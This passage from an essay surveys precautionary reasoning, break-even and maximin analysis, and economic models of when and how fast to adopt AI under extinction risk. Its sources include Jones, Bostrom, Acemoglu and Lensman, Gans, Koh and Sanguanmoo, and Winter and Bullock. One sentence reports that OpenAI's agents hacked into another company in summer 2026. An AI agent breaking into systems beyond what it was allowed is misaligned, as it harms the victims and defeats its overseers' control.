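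The paralysis argument does not defeat weaker versions of the principle. Sunstein himself accepted that a government may regulate without being certain of harm, and that preventing a small chance of disaster can be worth the money. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration only rules out an excuse for delay, so it cannot forbid every option. Steel's adjustable standard of evidence is designed to prevent paralysis.

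Phillips-Robins replies that any such threshold brings back probabilities. A 0.01 percent chance of a nuclear accident might be acceptable while a 0.001 percent chance of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory is not, and officials who can make that comparison might as well do a full cost-benefit analysis. He overstates the point, because a regulator can require a known mechanism of harm without estimating the probability of that harm. But he is right that a flexible principle does little to help officials decide which precautions to take or how much to spend. Officials who follow Steel, for example, still have to decide how demanding their safety target should be, and it is hard to see how they could do that without considering cost.

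### Break-even analysis and the objections to maximin

Weighing consequences normally requires probabilities, so it is hard to do under deep uncertainty. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls uncertainty bounded if officials can give only a range of probabilities, such as a 1 to 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and pure if they cannot give even a range.

When uncertainty is bounded, regulators can often use break-even analysis, in which they work out how large a measure's benefits must be to cover its costs. Suppose a cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth adopting even if its benefits fall at the bottom of that range. The same reasoning can count against a precaution. If a new technology would impose costs of $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500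 billion, a ban would be a mistake. The method fails when the ranges overlap, for example if the costs and the benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion.

Regulators in that position may be drawn to maximin. Sunstein considers four objections to it, from weakest to strongest. The weakest is that the case for maximin is trivial. People should remove a danger of catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so, but real precautions are expensive, so Gardiner's requirement that people care little about the gains they give up seldom holds for disputed policies. Sunstein thinks the requirement isn't met for climate change, because countries that followed maximin would spend enormous sums at once and higher energy prices would increase unemployment and poverty. He expects eliminating the worst cases from AI to sacrifice extraordinary gains in health and safety as well as money.

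Another objection, which economists raised against Rawls, is that only someone with infinite risk aversion would always choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Sunstein replies that this assumes people know how unlikely the outcome is, which they do not under deep uncertainty.

Other economists deny that deep uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices imply one. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that this does not mean the dogs never face uncertainty. Likewise, a person can draw a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of blue and green without knowing the odds.

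Sunstein is most sympathetic to the objection that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators of food safety or air pollution have many past cases to learn from. Even for pandemics or climate change, regulators may be able to give a range. But he adds that such cases do arise, and that "we are living with some of them".

Sunstein concludes that nobody has ruled out maximin as a rational choice under deep uncertainty. He proposes a rough cost-benefit test, requiring no probabilities, for when to follow it. Officials should consider how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose allowing a technology would at best bring net benefits of $2 billion a year and at worst a net loss of $10 million. Maximin requires a ban, but Sunstein thinks regulators might reasonably reject it because the loss is small and the possible gain is very large.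 He warns that a regulator who looks only at worst cases may also prevent "miracles", his term for extremely good outcomes. Money is also limited, so a society that paid to eliminate 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability might have nothing left to prevent very serious harms that had a 90 percent chance of happening.

The test favours maximin when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar and the precaution does not cost too much. Sunstein thinks that in the hardest cases decision theory cannot supply an answer and officials must use their judgement. Although he is the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, he considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he accepts that some of these measures will turn out to be excessive.

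Sunstein had defended a version of the principle much earlier, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), where he recommended precautions against the worst case when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gave three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and probabilities may be unavailable. Only the last reason depends on deep uncertainty, so his principle also covers cases that Gardiner's conditions exclude, in which officials have reliable probabilities but neglect them. Where probabilities are missing, both men support cheap precautions against realistic catastrophes. Gardiner's argument does not cover expensive precautions, but Sunstein would weigh their cost against the size of the catastrophe and might still accept it.

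### Catastrophic risk in American cost-benefit analysis

American agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, when they compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. Phillips-Robins proposed amending it so that agencies would apply cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks, which he defines as threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people, and to existential risks such as human extinction.

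Unlike Sunstein, he considers the idea of deep uncertainty incoherent in practical policymaking. A government cannot decline to choose a policy the way a person can decline a bet, and every choice, including doing nothing, implies a judgement about probabilities. He thinks officials should respond to poor estimates by making better ones. His argument shows that officials act as if they had probabilities, but not that the implied figures are reliable enough to guide them, which is what Sunstein doubts.

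Phillips-Robins also warns against relying on the numbers alone. Many kinds of catastrophe have fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme events are far more common than on a bell curve. Share prices behave the same way. The largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2021 was about 50 percent, but the expected maximum on a bell curve with the same average and spread would be about 16 percent. Under some assumptions, fat tails make the expected loss infinite, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued about climate change.

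Another danger is that tiny probabilities dominate the calculation. Richard Posner, an American judge, put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. At $600 trillion, a measure costing $600 million breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and nobody could tell a reduction that small from none. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to back up any such result with a plausible argument in words.

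The Office of Management and Budget replaced the 2003 version of the circular in November 2023. Under the old version, agencies discounted future benefits at both 3 and 7 percent a year. Among other changes, the new version dropped the 7 percent rate and started from 2 percent, which greatly increases the present value of preventing distant catastrophes. Preventing a trillion dollars of damage a century from now is worth about $1.2 billion today at 7 percent, but about $138 billion at 2 percent.

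OMB rescinded the revision of Circular A-4 in early 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Cordes (2026) defended the case for an update, with some reservations, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. The White House still requires cost-benefit analysis. In *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Speck (November 2026) reported that two tax specialists had proposed exempting their field from this requirement.

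How agencies carry out the analysis matters as much as the guidance. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of certain air pollution controls, saying that the figures conveyed too much certainty. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the agency would still quantify the reductions in emissions, and that the Clean Air Act does not make its standards depend on a comparison in dollars. But when an agency states costs in dollars and benefits only in tonnes, readers can easily treat uncertain benefits as worth nothing.

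### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. In his first model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* but brings a yearly risk *δ* of human extinction. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to use it. Consumption rises from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−*δT*). Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as:

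*δ* × *v*(*c*) < *g*

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, so the left side measures the expected loss of life and the right side measures the extra growth. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. Jones assumes very high growth of 10 percent a year. If the yearly extinction risk is 1 percent, the left side is 6 percent and AI is worth using. At a 2 percent risk, the left side is 12 percent and society should shut AI down immediately.

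As people grow richer, *v* rises, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on *γ*, a measure of risk aversion. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When it is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, society should stop using AI when *v* reaches 10:

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
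|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

In a second model, all the extinction risk comes when society adopts AI, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth accepting. He considers 10 percent growth and a "singularity" that immediately makes consumption infinite. In some cases AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

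| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2, even infinite wealth justifies little risk because wellbeing has a ceiling. On the model's scale, wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, and ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would bring it closer to 7 anyway. Longer lives justify more risk because a lower death rate directly offsets extinction risk. With infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, giving the future more weight through a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI extends them.

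Jones made up the yearly extinction risks and uses the models to show what the answer depends on. He leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until it has reduced the risk. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than his figures suggest.

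### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy if the risk *x* that it kills everyone were below about 97 percent, because (1 − *x*) × 1,400 would be greater than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the risk would have to be below about 33 percent.

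In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom then supposes that safety research reduces the risk over time. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, a year's delay removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But about 2.5 percent of people die of other causes during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss almost balance, so the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years. The best delay is longer for people who give less weight to the distant future. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the eight months become 2.6 years. At that rate, if the risk is 50 percent and research cannot reduce it, the risk is too high to justify a launch at any date.

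Bostrom expects AI safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He tentatively suggests developing that system quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before fully deploying it. Like Sunstein, he stresses that precautions can backfire. A badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. If hardware kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be dangerously abrupt.

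These results, like the higher figures in Jones's second table, depend on AI making lives much longer. If ordinary medicine or less capable AI could slow ageing, people would lose less by waiting for a safer system. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could postpone the best launch date considerably.

Häggström, who has long admired Bostrom's work, attacked *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in *Full speed ahead* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that people alive today also care whether humanity survives them, and that a failed launch could leave people in conditions worse than death. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse counting only existing people as his overall view, but thought it worth working out what follows from it. Including future generations can reverse the paper's advice.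 Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction.

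## The case for slowing down while learning

Bostrom treated the launch of superintelligence as a question of timing, and many economists take the same view of risky technologies in general. People usually understand a technology's dangers better over time, so a government can adopt it now, wait for better evidence, or start small and expand if nothing goes wrong. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

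How much a delay helps depends on how people learn about a technology's dangers. They can learn by waiting, as research and the passage of time reveal the dangers without wider use, or learn by doing, as they develop or use more of the technology. Delay gives researchers time, but it also postpones discoveries that require wider use.

### When waiting is worth its cost

Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, it yields no benefit and causes a single, irreversible loss of 100.

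| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, adopt if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, adopt anyway | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting to learn whether the technology is safe is slightly better than going ahead immediately. Waiting gives up a benefit of 10 if the technology is safe, an average loss of 9, but it avoids a loss of 100 if the technology is dangerous, an average gain of 10. Waiting is pointless if officials learn nothing in the meantime, because they lose the first period's benefit and then face the same gamble.

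Real research misses things. Let *q* be the fraction of dangerous technologies that researchers detect, and suppose they never raise a false alarm. Officials who wait, and then adopt unless the researchers find a danger, can expect:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − *q*) × 100 = 10*q* − 1

Waiting is worth more than 8 only when *q*, the share of dangerous technologies that researchers catch, exceeds 0.9. If they catch four in five, waiting is worth 7, so officials should adopt at once. Waiting is also worth less than 8 if researchers catch every dangerous technology but wrongly condemn more than one safe technology in nine.

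The choice also depends on the chance of danger and on whether adoption can be reversed. If the chance of danger is 15 percent, adopting now is worth only 2, and waiting is better when *q* is above about 0.57. At 5 percent, adopting now is worth 14, while waiting is worth 9.5 even with perfect research. Reversibility can also remove the case for delay. If officials could limit the loss to 20 by quickly withdrawing a dangerous technology, adopting now would be worth 16 at the original 10 percent risk.

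These comparisons all use expected value. Someone who applied the lexical model and counted the loss of 100 as a catastrophe would adopt the technology only if research ruled out the danger completely.

### The irreversibility effect

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave this reasoning a general form in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered wild land that people could develop now or later but could never restore. Nobody yet knew how much future generations would value it. A planner who expects to learn the answer has a reason to preserve more of the land today than one who ignores the prospect of learning, even if neither is averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy would generally restrict development to some extent. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year, and economists call it the irreversibility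 effect.

Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of preservation quasi-option value. In the example above, a planner who ignored learning would value waiting at 0, because she would then never adopt the technology. A planner who expected to learn the truth would value waiting at 9. Researchers studying business investment developed a separate concept of option value, so estimates from the two fields are not interchangeable (Traeger 2013, *What's the Option?*).

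According to the OECD, quasi-option value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The OECD also notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible. For example, a government that pays for specialised equipment to cut emissions may be unable to recover the money if the threat turns out to be small. Option value can therefore favour delaying either the precaution or the technology.

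The 1974 results covered all-or-nothing choices and cases in which benefits rise in proportion to the activity. Most environmental decisions are about how much of something to use, and each extra unit usually brings less benefit than the last. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) provides a test for such cases. The test depends on how much one more unit of use today would raise or lower expected future welfare, and how that amount varies with the probability of danger. If a graph of that amount against the probability is concave (curved like an arch), the prospect of better information is a reason to use less today, and if it is convex (curved like a bowl), the prospect is a reason to use more.

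The test works because better research spreads out the estimates people might later hold. An estimate of 10 percent might fall to 1 percent or rise to 60 percent, although the average of the possible later estimates is still 10 percent. If the graph is an arch, the average height at two distant points is lower than the height at the point between them, so better research lowers the expected value of using more today. The test is hard to apply because the shape of the graph depends on how people will respond to what they learn.

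### Prudence and risk aversion

The economists Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, turned this test into a condition on people's preferences. In their model, a society uses a possibly toxic product in two periods, in amounts *c*₁ and *c*₂. A fraction *k* of what it uses in the first period remains toxic in the second. The damage per unit, *x*, is unknown at first, but scientists produce evidence, *y*, before society chooses *c*₂. Society chooses *c*₁ to maximise:

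*u*(*c*₁) + E[max over *c*₂ of E(*v*(*c*₂ − *x*(*kc*₁ + *c*₂)) given *y*)]

The functions *u* and *v* convert consumption into wellbeing in the first and second periods. Gollier and his co-authors compared two societies that have the same beliefs today but expect evidence of different quality. They asked which society should use less of the product in the first period.

Better evidence has two opposing effects. It lets people match their later use to the true danger, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to make sacrifices now. But people who will react to the evidence also face a more variable future, and a prudent person prepares for that by holding back today. Two measures capture the strength of these effects:

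- Absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how strongly a person dislikes a small gamble. It governs the first effect.
- Absolute prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much more a person saves when her future income becomes riskier. It governs the second.

Gollier and colleagues proved that expected learning justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion, or *P* > 2*A*. Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, which means that people's attitude to gambling a given share of their consumption stays the same as they grow richer. Its coefficient is *γ*, the measure of risk aversion in Jones's models, and the condition then becomes simple:

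*v*(*c*) = *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*)

*v*′ = *c*^(−*γ*), *v*″ = −*γc*^(−*γ*−1), *v*‴ = *γ*(*γ* + 1)*c*^(−*γ*−2)

*A* = *γ*/*c* and *P* = (*γ* + 1)/*c*

So *P* > 2*A* when *γ* + 1 > 2*γ*, which means *γ* < 1. If *γ* is 1, *v* is the logarithm of consumption and expected learning makes no difference. Published estimates of *γ* ranged from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence did not settle whether expecting to learn is a reason to do more now or to do less. At the values of 2 and 3 that Jones considered, it is a reason to do less.

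That conclusion changes if society cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays naturally. Gollier and colleagues ran a numerical example with and without this constraint. They increased the evidence from none to a message that shifts the odds between high and low damage from 50–50 to 70–30.

| *γ* | Effect on first-period use, no constraint | Effect with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls from 10 to 4 | Falls from 10 to less than 2 |
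| 1 | None | Falls once the evidence is good enough |
| 2 | Rises | Can fall or rise, depending on the quality of the evidence |

This result covers only the effect of expecting to learn, so a society with a *γ* of 2 may still have excellent reasons to restrict a product, such as a high expected loss. The condition *P* > 2*A* guarantees earlier prevention for a standard family of utility functions, for small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of damage. For other combinations of preferences and risks, expecting to learn can lead to either more or less early prevention, even when *P* > 2*A*.

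Fisher returned to the subject with two colleagues in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), which argued that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than this research implied, because *P* > 2*A* is a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. The paper also questioned the role of risk aversion. In the standard formula, *γ* determines both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to shift consumption between periods. When the paper separated the two in simulations of a savings decision, the effect failed only if people were reluctant to shift consumption, whatever their attitude to risk. This suggests that a strong desire for steady consumption weakens the case for early sacrifice more than a dislike of risk does. But the simulations modelled saving rather than pollution, so they do not directly overturn the earlier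 result.

### Gradual adoption of AI

Private companies have little reason to follow any of these rules if other people bear the harm. Gollier and Treich (2003) concluded in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. Whether to slow down became a pressing question for AI in March 2023, when an open letter called on laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Economists began to ask whether slowing such a promising technology could ever make sense.

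*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) found that the chance to learn about a new technology's risks could justify adopting it more slowly. In the paper's model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology has a probability *μ* of eventually causing a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and each of these sectors has a probability *η* of being unable to switch back. As long as no disaster happens, people become more confident that none will.

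When the two technologies suit every sector equally well, a sector should switch if:

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

Here *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are output with the new and old technologies, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates, and *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future. *D* is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if one is coming. The left side is the extra output from switching today. The right side is the chance of a disaster that traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose. Sectors with low potential damage should therefore switch first, and the rest should follow as *μ* falls.

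Acemoglu and Lensman illustrated this with a 20 percent initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it arrives, and a 50 percent chance that a sector is trapped. They assumed damage of one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming has fallen to about 8 percent, yet only about 3 percent of sectors should have switched to the new technology. Adoption then accelerates. It takes about 40 years to complete if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent.

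In the model, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Damage grows along with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

The long timetables depend heavily on the chosen numbers. Both illustrations start with a new technology no more productive than the old one, so society initially loses almost nothing by waiting. The 3.8 percent growth rate is also very close to the 4 percent discount rate, and the model's optimal adoption falls to zero as the gap between them closes. The 20 percent risk is simply double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

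A deeper limitation is that people in the model learn at the same speed no matter how little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mostly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn. The model also counts every year without a disaster as evidence of safety. If dangers appear only in much more capable systems, years of safe experience with weaker ones may be little evidence that the stronger ones are safe.

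The case for regulation is more robust, because it depends only on companies ignoring part of the harm they cause. For example, AI-generated disinformation might damage democracy while making money for social media platforms. Companies that ignore such harm adopt the technology too quickly, and sometimes in the wrong sectors first. A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm its companies ignore would correct this, but regulators would need to know a great deal about each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler rule that bars the technology from the sectors with the most potential for harm until a set date.

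### When faster adoption teaches more

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans changes the assumption about learning and reaches a different conclusion. He supposes that regulators discover harm only if people use AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible uses that society has adopted, so only full adoption is certain to reveal the truth.

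Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and that AI, if it is harmful, also does damage worth 20 in each period. Ignoring discounting, Gans's model then gives these shares as the best first-period adoption:

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 52% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
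| 60% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 60 percent row shows why learning by doing can favour speed. Full adoption has an expected value of −2 in the first period (10 − 0.6 × 20). But AI has a 40 percent chance of proving harmless and bringing another 10 in the second period, which adds 4 on average. If regulators can withdraw AI when it proves harmful, full adoption is worth 2 overall.

When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning from it moves both optimists and pessimists towards partial adoption. If the probability of harm is 40 percent, officials who could not learn would adopt AI everywhere, but those who expect to learn hold a quarter back. At 52 percent, officials who could not learn would reject AI, but those who expect to learn adopt almost half of it to find out more. If laboratories can discover the harm without any adoption, learning makes no difference in the model when adoption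 is reversible, and it can justify delay when adoption is irreversible.

In the example of a loss of 100, a small trial is a good compromise only if it is unusually informative. Suppose the loss is proportional to adoption and only use can expose the danger. If a trial covering 1 percent of the market reliably exposed it, starting with that trial would be worth 8.99, almost as much as learning the truth for free. If the chance of exposing it only equalled the share of the market covered, the best first step would be 95 percent adoption, which would be worth 8.03.

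Gans thinks laboratory tests work best for products that behave the same way in use as in the laboratory, and are less reliable when a product's effects depend on how people respond to it. A short test of AI in schools might find that it demotivates students but miss the benefits of personalised teaching that appear years later. A new social media algorithm might pass every test and still change behaviour once millions of people use it.

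Gans's argument best fits the harms he had in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. It gives no reason to hurry if the first clear sign of danger would be the catastrophe itself. He also considers only one policymaker. In practice, countries can learn from AI use elsewhere, so each may prefer to let others try it first.

### An adaptive speed limit

Each of the two models allows for only one way of learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both ways and for connections between them. For example, a side effect might become visible only after a technology has been in wide use for several years.

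In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back. The technology is either good or dangerous. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too eager to scale up because it captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes part of the harm. The regulator does not know exactly what the company knows or how eager it is, so she looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result across all these possibilities.

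Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that an adaptive speed limit achieves this. At each date, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level she would choose if she controlled it herself with only her own information. The company pays nothing if it stays within the cap, which it may not exceed. The regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives.

In the two-period example, suppose the company would bear only 20 of the loss of 100. It values adopting now at 16 and waiting at 9, so it adopts now, although society would do slightly better if it waited. The regulator can prevent this by setting a limit of zero in the first period and lifting it if research shows that the technology is safe. The regulator does not need a second rule for a company that adopts more slowly than the limit allows, because a company that is too eager but still holds back has probably learned something bad enough that society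 should want it to hold back too.

The second theorem concerns credibility. A regulator who announces a policy may later be tempted to abandon it, and a company that expects this will behave differently from the start. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and never leaves the regulator with a clearly better alternative later. The theorems still hold if safety researchers can also make a dangerous technology safe, given time.

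Neither theorem implies that AI companies should slow down now. The best limit could be so high that it never constrains them, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where it should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this at the start of June 2026, before OpenAI's agents hacked into another company that summer. The model also includes only one company, which a regulator can stop completely, so it does not address a race between companies or countries.

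### Policies that keep options open

A government could apply these ideas by setting temporary limits and relaxing or tightening them as evidence arrives. The European Commission takes a step in this direction by requiring reviews of precautionary measures as science develops. Governments could also write conditional rules, sometimes called if-then commitments, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. Some AI companies have made similar commitments, promising stronger safeguards once their models reach certain capabilities.

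Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI want governments to prepare without slowing AI down. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from four assumptions:

- AI as transformative as the agricultural or industrial revolution could arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to manage them.
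- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Governments will take years to build the institutions that can provide it.

They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well later. AI companies would report safety information to the government and publish the less sensitive parts, and independent auditors would check their claims. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers. Governments would test models themselves, help companies protect their systems from theft, and hire far more technical experts. Bullock (2026) later presented this as a better approach than either leaving AI to the market or restricting the most advanced models until developers prove them safe.

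Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update easily. California's legislature passed a safety bill in 2024 that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but if it had become law, the threshold would soon have been out of date. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model built on a system whose final training run cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have required a new law, whereas a regulator with the power to define which models are covered could have responded much faster.

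Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" in its budget, since it would have governments spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. They reason that the stakes are so high that a measure with even a 5 percent chance of some positive effect would justify its cost many times over. This follows only if the effect is large. Expertise is scarce as well as money, because an expert who joins one programme cannot work on another. Sunstein's warning about paying to prevent 20 different catastrophes also applies.

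Even so, the case for modest versions of these measures is strong. In the two-period example, better testing raises *q*, and the ability to withdraw a technology quickly reduces the loss. Both are useful whether or not the government decides to wait. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that regulators with more power may use it too soon or abuse it. So they want elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and they left wider emergency powers out of their proposals.

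Winter and Bullock's strategy, radical optionality, preserves a different option from the one Arrow and Fisher wanted to protect. A planner who leaves land wild can still decide never to develop it. Under radical optionality, companies keep building more capable AI, so governments can still choose how to regulate it but may lose the chance to prevent a dangerous system from existing. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation would no longer be enough if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing. They also concede that people may disagree about when AI is advanced enough to make regulation urgent.

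## The case for going ahead and correcting mistakes

Winter and Bullock would let AI companies proceed while governments prepare to intervene. Supporters of an older school of thought see going ahead with a technology as the main way people make it safe. They would allow new technology by default and concentrate on noticing, limiting and repairing the harm it does. They accept that some people will suffer, but they think a society that forbids risky experiments becomes poorer, learns less about its hazards and copes worse with the ones it failed to foresee.

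### Wildavsky on trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky developed this argument in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky distinguish anticipation from resilience. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it. It works only if officials know what the harm will be, how probable it is and how to stop it without making things worse. Resilience means recovering from harm after it occurs and learning from it. It requires less foresight but relies more on general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and capable organisations. For example, a stockpile of vaccine against one strain of flu helps only if that strain arrives, whereas good hospitals help in almost any epidemic.

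Wildavsky thought people discover most hazards by running into them. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of his work, explains that in a free society many people try new things on a small scale, some of them come to harm, and everyone else learns from their mistakes. Wildavsky called the alternative "trial without error", a rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee that it is safe. This rule blocks the trials that would supply much of the evidence about safety. He defended his view in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He said the accident did not refute him, because he had never claimed that mistakes would not happen.

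He also argued that wealth protects people. Wildavsky (1980) wrote in *Richer is Safer* that almost every increase in industrialisation and wealth between 1870 and 1970 came with an increase in safety from accidents and disease. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate that a 15 percent rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. An expensive safety rule could therefore cause deaths by making people poorer. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, he concluded that a safety rule must save more people than it kills. If a country loses one life for every $20 million of lost income, a rule that costs $1 billion passes this test only if it saves more than 50 lives.

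The historical evidence does not show how large this effect is. Sewers, vaccines and factory safety laws spread during the same century, so wealth cannot explain all of the improvement. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, but in *Searching for Safety* (1988) he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

### Permissionless innovation

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), the policy analyst Adam Thierer proposed making this outlook the legal default. He compared the options to traffic lights, with red meaning that developers need permission before they proceed, green meaning that they do not, and many arrangements in between. Thierer favours the green light, which he calls permissionless innovation. Under this approach, people may experiment with a new technology unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will seriously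 harm society, and they deal with any other problems later.

Permissionless innovation puts the burden of proof on a technology's critics, reversing the Wingspread statement. It still allows regulation, but critics must make their case early, when few people have used the technology and evidence is scarcest. The American think tank ITIF (2019) took a similar position on AI, warning that policies focused on hypothetical worst cases would slow its development and adoption. The Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* replies that minimally regulated AI has already caused a wide range of social and democratic harms.

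Going ahead by default also requires a way to repair damage. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that regulators cannot prevent harms they cannot foresee, so some harm is inevitable while society learns about AI. She recommends rules for particular uses, compensation for victims and insurance. These measures suit ordinary accidents, but insurance is useless against a disaster that bankrupts the insurers or leaves nobody to compensate.

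### The innovation principle

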